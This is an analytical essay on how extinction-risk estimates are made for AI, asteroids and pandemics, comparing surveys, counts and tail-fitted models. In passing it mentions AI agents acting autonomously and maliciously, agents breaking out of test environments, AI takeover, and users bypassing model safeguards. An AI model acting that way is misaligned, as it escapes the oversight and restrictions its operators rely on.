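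### Percentages, odds and earlier answers

The largest known effect of question format comes from the survey of college graduates that accompanied XPT. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%. Another group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

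The organisers introduced the examples and the "1 in X" form together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. One reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the numbers are fairly large, and odds used for lotteries. If so, either format could pull answers towards the numbers people usually see in it, and 1 in 15 million would be no more trustworthy than 5%.

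Nobody has shown how much the same effect changes experts' answers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought it would be smaller in the tournament because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters were more used to probabilities. The same reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' answers fell by only a factor of a thousand, their 3% would become 0.003%.

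Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something tiny. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave answers far above 10%, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny risks. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. That is weaker evidence, because people who find the danger believable are more likely to keep thinking about it. Her first two arguments seem right for people with a settled opinion, but the college graduates may not have had one, in which case neither of their answers reflected an estimate they actually held.

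Dividing up points may also distort answers by pulling them toward an even split. In the study of 272 experts, MIT FutureTech had each person share 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea would naturally give 20 points to each. In Scribner's chart of the results, the average shares for the catastrophic level range from 12.8% to 21.5%, which is close to an even split. The experts may have believed the risks were that high, but this format can't rule out that some of them were spreading their points fairly evenly.

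Earlier answers can also influence later ones, as the repeated 5% in XPT's briefing material may have done. Kauk found what looks like an extreme case when he put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. In 18% of cases, the accompanying explanation referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. The 241 models therefore shouldn't count as 241 additional opinions, and people who consult a chatbot before filling in the next survey may repeat the old figures and so appear to confirm them.

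### What has changed since 2015

Pamlin gave AI the same range for infinite threshold and infinite impact because he expected the outcome to be nearly all or nothing. XPT's participants, however, apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The AI experts' median for extinction was 25% of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 18%. Some participants argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by spending resources to hunt them down.

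This only compares one group's judgement with another's, so it doesn't refute Pamlin. Infinite impact also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which XPT's extinction question left out. But the identical ranges now look like an assumption that needs defending, and a new edition of the 2015 table should give AI a higher figure at the threshold level.

Some of the 2015 report's other statements about AI are out of date. Companies now build and sell the kind of working system that Pamlin said nobody claimed to be able to describe in detail. Thousands of researchers, dozens of superforecasters and many members of the public have added their probabilities to those of his small group of enthusiasts. There are also incidents to study, including recent cases Scribner cites in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, though he also cites the 2026 International AI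 Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. But Armstrong's warning that predictions about AI are very unreliable still holds.

None of this produces a frequency of extinction. There have been no extinctions so far, and nobody can say how many trials there have been. If each released model is a trial and there have been 1,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.3% per model. If each year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a trial, there have been four, and the interval runs from 0 to about 53% per year. Both calculations assume that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, but the worry is that future systems will be much more capable.

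Researchers could estimate how often smaller failures occur, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. To estimate the probability of extinction from that frequency, they would also need to know what share of these failures escalate to extinction. None has so far, so researchers can't tell from the record whether that share is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

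## Asteroid estimates: frequencies from counting

Asteroids have hit the Earth many times, so astronomers can estimate the chance of a large impact by counting past impacts, whereas there are no AI catastrophes to count. None of those impacts wiped out humanity, however, so an extinction estimate has to multiply the chance of a large impact by the chance that it would kill everyone. The chance that it would kill everyone is a matter of judgement, as it is for AI, but the extinction estimate can't be higher than the chance of a large impact, which comes from counts.

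### From a count to a chance per century

Astronomers start with telescope surveys of near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits come within about 30 million miles (48 million km) of the Earth's. No survey has found them all, so NASA counts the asteroids in a portion of the sky and estimates the whole population from that count, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km and an estimated 50 still to find, for an estimated total of 924.

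The rate of impacts is the number of asteroids multiplied by how often an average one hits the Earth. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) quotes an estimate of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids of 1 km or more. With 924 of them in orbit, an average one would hit about once every 460 million years.

Craters provide a separate count of impacts. Erosion has worn away many of the Earth's craters, but the Moon has kept a much longer record. The sources for the asteroid figures in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* include a 1994 study of craters on the Moon and other planets. Scientists can also estimate an asteroid's size from its crater. In a table in the 2015 report, an asteroid 3 km across leaves a 60 km crater and one 16 km across leaves a 250 km crater.

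A *size-frequency curve* plots the rate of impacts against asteroid size. The values below come from the same table, except for the chances per century, which are calculated from the intervals.

| Diameter | Average interval | Chance per century | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 1,000 years | 9.5% | Destroys an area the size of a city |
| 350 m | 16,000 years | 0.62% | Destroys a small state; ocean-wide tsunamis |
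| 1.7 km | 250,000 years | 0.04% | Dust affects the climate and crops freeze |
| 3 km | 1 million years | 0.01% | Climate change and widespread fires |
| 7 km | 10 million years | 0.001% | Probable mass extinction |
| 16 km | 100 million years | 0.0001% | Large mass extinction |

The chances per century come from the *Poisson* formula, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost equal to λt when λt is small. For an impact that happens on average once every 100 million years, λt is 100 / 100,000,000, so the chance per century is about 1 in a million. For the 75 m asteroid, λt is 10% but the chance is 9.5%, because some centuries have more than one impact, which leaves more centuries with none.

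The formula can also convert a frequency into an asteroid size. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.00013% per century corresponds to one event every 77 million years, which is the formula's rate for asteroids of 14 or 15 km. Their 0.01% for the infinite threshold corresponds to one event every million years, exactly the formula's rate for 3 km asteroids. They didn't explain how they arrived at either figure, so the 3 km match may be a coincidence.

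Even good counts leave some uncertainty. The 2015 report's text gives an interval of 20 million years between impacts of 5 km or more, but its table implies about 4 million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote 6 million. A 2013 study of the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, suggested that there may be ten times as many asteroids tens of metres across as scientists had thought. There are very few giant impacts to count. One in the last 100 million years, taken alone, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 impacts per 100 million years. The curve helps because it draws on the far more numerous smaller impacts and on the asteroids still in orbit.

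### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

In 1998 astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids larger than 1 km, some 20% of the total, according to the magazine *Astronomy* (2025). NASA's 2025 figures put the share at about 95%. For asteroids larger than 140 m, NASA had found 11,373 and estimated that 14,000 remained, which puts the share found at about 45%. Congress had set a goal of 90% by 2020. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at roughly 40%, according to The Washington Times (2026). NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find most of the rest, no later than 2028, and expects the search to take another 10 to 12 years.

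Some asteroids arrive before anyone notices them. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, which is 60 to 130 m across, on the day it flew past the Earth well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD, which may be as large as 200 m, only after it had passed.

Finding an asteroid and calculating its orbit can rule out an impact for decades ahead. If asteroids of 1 km or more hit the Earth once every 500,000 years, the long-run chance of an impact is 1 in 5,000 per century. If all 874 known ones will miss the Earth in the next hundred years, only the 50 undiscovered ones matter for that period. They make up 5.4% of the total, so if the long-run risk is spread evenly across all of them, known and undiscovered, the chance drops to about 1 in 92,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a similar estimate of 1 in 120,000 by Toby Ord.

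The long-run frequency of impacts is still 1 in 5,000 per century, but the surveys give people good reason to assign a much lower probability to an impact this century.

The 2015 report's estimate of 0.00013% may therefore be too high for the coming century if it is a long-run average. The largest asteroids are the easiest to spot, according to EarthSky. If astronomers have already found every near-Earth asteroid larger than 10 km, much of the remaining risk at that size comes from comets. These can arrive from the outer solar system with little warning and aren't included in the asteroid counts.

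Finding a dangerous asteroid early might also give people time to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). But Dimorphos is only 151 m across. An asteroid 10 km across has about 290,000 times the volume, and nobody has a spacecraft ready to deflect even a small asteroid.

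### 2024 YR4: a probability that kept changing

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m across that had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance then rose above 3% before falling to almost zero.

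The estimated chance of an impact rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032, and the Earth was still inside the region they hadn't ruled out. Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.3 million km long that crosses the Earth. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 430,000 km and it still crosses the Earth, the chance is 3%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer crosses the Earth, the chance is practically zero.

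An asteroid's estimated chance of impact can triple and then fall to zero without anyone making a mistake. If an estimate of 1% is correct, the chance that it will ever rise to 3% is at most one in three. Of the asteroids that do reach 3%, about 97 in 100 should miss.

NASA eventually took 2024 YR4 off its risk list, according to the agency's documentary *Planetary Defenders* (2026). The chance of an impact on the Moon had meanwhile risen to 4.3%, but new observations by the James Webb Space Telescope settled the question (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026). GameStar's *Kollision abgesagt* (2026) had already reported in August that the asteroid would miss the Moon. A late-September headline, *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026), still treated a lunar impact as possible, but it was probably based on the older estimate.

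Astronomers can check their predicted orbit for an asteroid like this before 2032, because the same orbit predicts where the asteroid will appear in the sky next week, and anyone with a good enough telescope can look. Radar makes the predictions more precise. In March 2021, radar measurements of Apophis, a much larger asteroid, reduced the uncertainty about its position during its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). This ruled out its remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068.

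In December 2026, ESA's risk list contained 2,221 of the 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids. Astronomers rate the listed objects on the Palermo Scale, which compares an object's chance of impact with the average chance that something at least as large will hit in the same period. Each point on the scale is a factor of ten. One of the highest-rated new entries, 2026 WM3, reached −3.5 for a possible impact in 2045, meaning its chance of impact was about 3,000 times lower than that average. Its impact probability was already falling by the end of November.

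Astronomers have so many objects to follow that they can build a track record for their predictions, which forecasters of extinction lack. But that record covers only orbits. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 could wreck a city, but tracking its path provides no evidence about whether a much larger one would kill everyone.

### Would a large impact kill everyone?

The best-known large impact made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago. The asteroid was about 10 km across, and it probably helped wipe out more than 75% of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. An impact of this size would throw up enough dust to block sunlight around the world. During the resulting *impact winter*, crops would fail and most people far from the crater would be at risk of starvation.

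Researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive a large impact. Ord thinks a 10 km asteroid would carry a high risk of extinction, although people might survive. He considers extinction less likely for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across but doesn't rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts this view with a 2022 paper by Salotti, who expects some populations to survive even an impact like Chicxulub. In the 2015 report, Armstrong argued that unless an impact made the planet unlivable, people would die out only if civilisation collapsed and further shocks killed the survivors.

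Researchers disagree about how big an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite work that puts the threshold above 1 km and the frequency of impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis at only about once in 15 million years. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed in 2018 that 100 m should count as potentially catastrophic, because nobody knows how well modern civilisation would cope. Asteroids of that size hit Earth every few thousand years.

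Smaller disasters provide some evidence about whether humanity would survive an impact. An eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma would have global effects like those of a 1.5 km asteroid, according to an estimate in the 2015 report. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, although some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity. Asteroids of 1 km or more hit Earth once every 500,000 years on average, so our genus, *Homo*, has lived through about four such impacts. Disasters of this size are therefore probably survivable, at least for hunter-gatherers. Impacts by asteroids of 5 km or more are so rare that *Homo* has probably never experienced one.

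The next table gives the long-run chance of extinction per century from asteroids of 5 km or more, using two of the impact rates above and different judgements about survival.

| Chance that an impact kills everyone | One impact every 6 million years | One impact every 20 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |
| 26% | 0.00043% | 0.00013% |
| 10% | 0.00017% | 0.00005% |
| 1% | 0.000017% | 0.000005% |

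Pamlin and Armstrong's figure appears in the second row, although they may have reached it another way, and "infinite impact" also includes collapses without recovery. The judgements differ by a factor of 100, compared with about three for the rates. Most of the uncertainty in an asteroid extinction estimate therefore comes from the judgements, which can't be made by counting.

The counts still matter because they set a ceiling on the extinction risk from asteroids, and no count does this for AI. If every impact by an asteroid at least 5 km across killed everyone, the long-run extinction risk from these impacts would be 1 in 60,000 per century. Even if every impact by an asteroid at least 1 km across killed everyone, the risk would be 1 in 5,000.

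### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the extinction risk from natural hazards without treating an impact and its consequences separately. They relied on the fact that humans have survived every asteroid, eruption and other natural disaster for at least 200,000 years, including any kinds that scientists haven't thought of.

Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be only about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a rate that high is unlikely but possible. Longer survival records reduce the upper limit on μ. The table converts these limits to chances per century.

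| Survival record | Rate that would give a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Rate that would give a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (human fossils from Ethiopia) | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 0.012% | 0.069% |

The limit of 1 in 14,000 per year is about 1 in 145 per century, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 1 in 870 per century.

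The lowest of these limits, 0.012%, is about 70 times the 2015 report's combined figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes. The survival record would therefore reveal a huge underestimate of natural risk, but it can't confirm that 0.00013% is right.

### The objection that only survivors can look back

Nobody can observe their own species' extinction. If humans need a long time to develop science, anyone who studies the fossil record will find a long history of survival, however dangerous that history was. This is an *observation selection effect*. In the 2015 report, Armstrong warned that it may lead people to underestimate the danger from asteroids, because if an impact had happened more recently, there might be nobody around to study it.

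Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by modelling how long it takes a species to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose humans typically die out within 1,000 years but typically need a million years to develop science. A few lucky populations will develop it before they die out, nearly all of them after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a much shorter history than ours have found.

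In this model, the effect on the limits is small. Even if science takes on average far longer than 200,000 years to appear, the likelihood of a given rate changes only from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The stricter limit for the 200,000-year record rises from 0.69% to 0.83% per century, and the looser one from 0.12% to 0.19%.

The objection is much stronger if science can't appear early. If it always takes exactly 195,000 years, every species that can ask the question has survived for at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. The limit then rises from 0.12% to about 4.5% per century.

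Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the yearly extinction rate were 1 in 10,000, the odds against surviving 200,000 years would be hundreds of millions to one. It seems more likely to them that science might have developed unusually early, so they ask why anyone would accept such a lucky escape but reject early science. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe.

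This is a good reply, though it may underestimate how much held early humans back. Farming, which probably had to come before science, began on several continents within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A shared obstacle such as the climate could have made early science very unlikely everywhere.

Evidence from other species is less open to the objection, because their extinction wouldn't have stopped humans from studying them. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about a 0.018% chance per century for any one species. With a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the typical lifespan of human species and their close relatives is about 970,000 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 0.01% per century. Both figures are well below the limits inferred from humanity's 200,000 years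 of survival.

### Why the limit doesn't cover new technologies

The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the 200,000 years of human history. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI systems did not exist for nearly all of that time, so humanity's survival so far is no evidence that people will survive them.

Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. In a 2023 paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, Baum warns that the survival limit leaves out how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Hunter-gatherers didn't depend on electricity or worldwide trade in food, but they also couldn't store years of grain or track asteroids, so the overall effect of modern conditions on the risk of extinction isn't obvious.

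The limit is still useful when someone claims that modern life has made a natural hazard much more dangerous. For example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease would mean that modern conditions had multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest limit is right. Anyone making the claim has to explain what caused that increase.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural extinction. But neither number comes from counting, because Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement and the one in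 a thousand is an assumption.

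## Pandemic estimates: a record for natural outbreaks, judgement for engineered ones

In a list of risks, "pandemic" can mean a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Historians have recorded hundreds of natural epidemics, so researchers can estimate how often severe ones occur, much as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. There is no comparable record of engineered pandemics, so those estimates depend on judgement almost as much as estimates for AI do.

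### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured each by its *intensity*, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, which would be about 46 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people.

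Marani and colleagues estimated the intensity of epidemics separately from the number that start each year. One curve fitted the intensities well across the whole period, but the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold, so they used the number from 2000 to 2019 to estimate today's risk. On their curve, about 0.35% of epidemics are at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic. At the recent rate of new epidemics, one that intense has a 0.25% chance of starting in any given year, which means one every 400 years on average.

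The table gives their average intervals, with the chances per century calculated from them.

| Intensity of the epidemic | Average interval today | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, as measured in 2021 | 59 years | 82% |
| COVID-19 if nobody had tried to contain it (eight times the deaths) | 209 years | 38% |
| The 1918 pandemic | 400 years | 22% |

The paper's opening summary gives 38% as the lifetime chance of a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", but that figure is for the uncontained version.

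The 95% confidence interval for the recurrence time of a pandemic as severe as 1918's is narrow, at 332 to 489 years. The researchers tested their curve by randomly changing every historical death toll by up to 50%. This allows for errors in old records, but not for a curve with the wrong shape. They also had death tolls for only 182 of the 395 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 they knew only when the epidemic happened and how long it lasted.

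They left out epidemics after 1945 and earlier ones that vaccines or treatments had ended, to describe how diseases behave without medical intervention. The curve may therefore overstate how deadly a new disease would be today. But new diseases may be emerging from animals more often as people change the environment. If the rate of emergence tripled, the average interval between pandemics like that of 1918 would fall to 127 years.

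### How heavy the tail is

Epidemic deaths have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. Some epidemics kill a thousand times as many people as a typical one. In the tail of Marani and colleagues' curve, the chance of exceeding an intensity i is proportional to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare (10^0.71 ≈ 5).

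Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found a similarly heavy tail in total deaths. Their data cover 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 pandemic account for nearly three quarters of the deaths.

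Cirillo and Taleb describe the tail with a parameter, ξ, such that the chance of exceeding x deaths is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and above 1 the distribution has no finite mean. The average of past death tolls would then never stabilize, because sooner or later a new epidemic would outweigh the earlier ones. They estimated ξ at 1.62.

Real death tolls do have a finite mean, since a disease can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb took the world population of 7.7 billion as an upper limit, fitted the curve to transformed data that have no such limit, and converted the result back. This gave a mean of about 7 million deaths per epidemic. The simple average of the historical figures is 4.9 million, about 30% less, because the worst epidemics that the curve allows for are missing from the record.

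They tested whether inaccurate records had produced the heavy tail. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied by up to 20%, and another 10,000 in which between one and seven epidemics were missing. Neither change altered the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that the tail estimate comes from only about 25 epidemics, those with more than roughly 200,000 deaths. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. Across that interval, an epidemic ten times as deadly goes from being 46 times as rare at the low end to little more than twice as rare at the high end.

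Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that they don't settle whether the distribution has a fat tail, because a power law and distributions without fat tails fit them equally well. These curves can be almost identical over the range of recorded epidemics and then separate beyond it, where there are no data to show which is right.

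The death tolls are also uncertain. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian range from 25 to 100 million deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's sources. Their figure for COVID-19, from April 2020, is 133,500. When Marani and colleagues wrote the following year, the count had passed 3.5 million.

Even so, the record is useful for pandemics that most people survive. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters and specialists in biological risk nearly agreed about the chance of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity (medians of 1% and 0.85%). They differed more on the other catastrophe and extinction questions about pathogens. To estimate the chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, most teams started from the historical frequency. According to Williams, they most often put it at 0.3% to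 0.35% a year, which implies about a 20-24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower because they thought medicine had made the world safer than the record suggests.

### From the worst pandemics to extinction

One could try to estimate extinction risk by extending Marani and colleagues' curve. A disease that killed everyone within a year would have an intensity of 1,000 per thousand, about 175 times that of the 1918 pandemic. Since 175^0.71 is about 40, on this curve such a disease would be about 40 times as rare as the 1918 pandemic, occurring once every 16,000 years on average. That is a 0.6% chance per century, about 6,000 times the 2015 report's figure for pandemics.

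Marani and colleagues made an almost equally strong claim in a conference abstract a few months before their article. They estimated that pandemics killing most of the world's population would now occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive.

Humanity's long survival is hard to reconcile with the extended curve. If the yearly chance of extinction had always been 1 in 16,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about four in a million. This is good reason to distrust an extension that goes 175 times beyond the most intense epidemic in the data. It doesn't quite refute the curve, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups and probably had fewer epidemics.

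Cirillo and Taleb describe pandemics as a "potentially existential risk", but their method rules out literal extinction, because deaths can approach the world's population but never reach it. Their fitted curve still implies that about 0.4% of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill over half of humanity, and that about 0.06% would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which XPT would have counted as extinction. Their data contain about one epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths per century, so the chance of extinction in XPT's sense is also roughly 0.06% per century, a tenth of the figure from the other curve.

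Neither figure should be taken seriously as an estimate. The second depends on how the chosen transformation behaves near the upper limit, and the 72 epidemics provide no evidence about that. The worst of them, the Black Death, killed about 35% of the people alive at the time, by the central estimate, over two decades.

Biology and history are better guides to whether a disease could kill everyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists several obstacles to this. The disease would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance and overcome every countermeasure. Evolution may also make such a disease less likely, because diseases that kill quickly often spread less well.

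Diseases have nevertheless wiped out other species, mostly amphibians, but also a species of rat on Christmas Island. Some human populations have come close. After European diseases arrived in North America, the Massachusett lost 86% of their people and the Western Abenaki 98%. These populations had no immunity, and several diseases often struck them at once. A 98% loss worldwide would be the worst event in history, but it would still leave 160 million people. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. An old disease is also less likely now to reach a large population with no previous exposure, because travel has already carried most human diseases around the world.

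No known natural disease is both as deadly as untreated rabies and as widespread as the 1918 influenza. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think evolution is unlikely to produce such a disease, but people might create one.

### Three models for engineered pandemics

People have used biological weapons before, but never on anything close to a scale that would threaten humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 confirmed or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. They halved this rate because many cases came from wars between great powers, which are rare, and most predate the treaty banning such weapons. The worst outbreak in the data they used killed an estimated 30,000 people.

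To estimate the risk of extinction, they used three separate models. The results below are per century.

| Model | Main inputs | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Median answers from the 2008 Oxford conference poll | 0.05% to 2% |
| Research accidents and misuse | Yearly chance of a pandemic from research, times 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law | Death tolls from past terrorism and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

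The lower end of the survey range is the median answer for a natural pandemic, and the upper end, 2%, is the median for an engineered one, so only the 2% belongs in a comparison of engineered risks. That figure comes from the same poll that Pamlin and Armstrong cited for AI.

The accident model starts with an assessment of research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. In that assessment, the yearly chance of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic was 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which was about as serious as accidents according to the assessment. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which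 gives a yearly chance of such a catastrophe between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

They call that last assumption "somewhat arbitrary" and intend it as a very cautious guess. It affects the result more than all the earlier work does. If the true share were one in 100, the model's range would be 0.016% to 0.8% per century, and its results would be higher than the power law's instead of mostly lower.

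The power-law model relies on earlier studies which found that deaths from terrorism and war, like deaths from epidemics, are heavy-tailed. The chance that an attack with chemical or biological weapons kills more than x people is roughly x^(−0.5), which is about 14 in a million for five billion people. The model assumes that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks killing more than five billion people would lead to extinction. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

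For wars, the exponent is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars on that scale, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. That gives an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million per year. The model extrapolates even further beyond the data than the epidemic examples do, since no terrorist attack or war has killed anything like five billion people. Using an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.41 would also make the estimated risk from war about seven times lower.

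The highest estimate for engineered pandemics, 2%, is 12,500 times the lowest. Rounding the three models' estimates to "0-2%" would hide as much as "0-10%" does for AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Why the record helps so little

The risks from engineered pandemics and AI are hard to estimate for much the same reasons. Attackers, unlike asteroids, can learn from failures, give up or choose another weapon. According to Williams, many XPT forecasters doubted that states would want a biological weapon at all, since it is hard to aim and other weapons are available. Others thought it might appeal to a country without nuclear weapons that wanted a deterrent. Estimating the risk therefore requires judging motives as well as biology.

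Technology is also changing the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models based on historical data rather than the survey leave out the main source of future danger, which is that advanced weapons may become much easier to make. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts XPT's forecasts into yearly risks. The specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic will nearly double from 2023-2030 to 2030-2050, while the natural risk will rise by half. They also imply that the engineered risk will fall after 2050, so a constant yearly rate is as poor a fit for engineered pandemics as it is for AI.

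Most XPT forecasters counted only past events that would have fully met the question's definition, and most questions about biological weapons had no such events. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempts, suspected attacks and near misses as well. Including these events can raise the estimated frequency from zero to a substantial level.

Engineered pandemics are still somewhat easier to study than an AI takeover, because researchers know how infectious diseases spread and kill, and they can count laboratory accidents. Fewer of the steps that could lead to extinction are unknown, but the step from a terrible pandemic to extinction is one of them.

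Natural and engineered pandemics should therefore have separate entries in any list. The frequency of natural pandemics as bad as that of 1918 is known to within perhaps a factor of a few, and humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from them. Estimates for engineered pandemics are the product of several guesses. The 2015 report listed synthetic biology separately, with a figure 100 times as high as the one for pandemics. If it had combined the two, the engineered risk would have made up nearly all of the total, and the long history of natural epidemics would have made that total seem better supported than it was.

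### How AI changes the forecasts

AI might help more people cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how that chance would change if large language models reached various levels of ability.

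| Scenario | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus in a laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures by AI companies to stop users bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The forecasters also assumed that AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private. They judged that these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase. This forecast assumes the measures work as intended, and nobody has measured their effect.

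Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts may have assumed that an AI that passed the test so early would also be improving quickly in other ways. Having seen one pass, they might decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

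A later experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave forecasters a reason to reconsider. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

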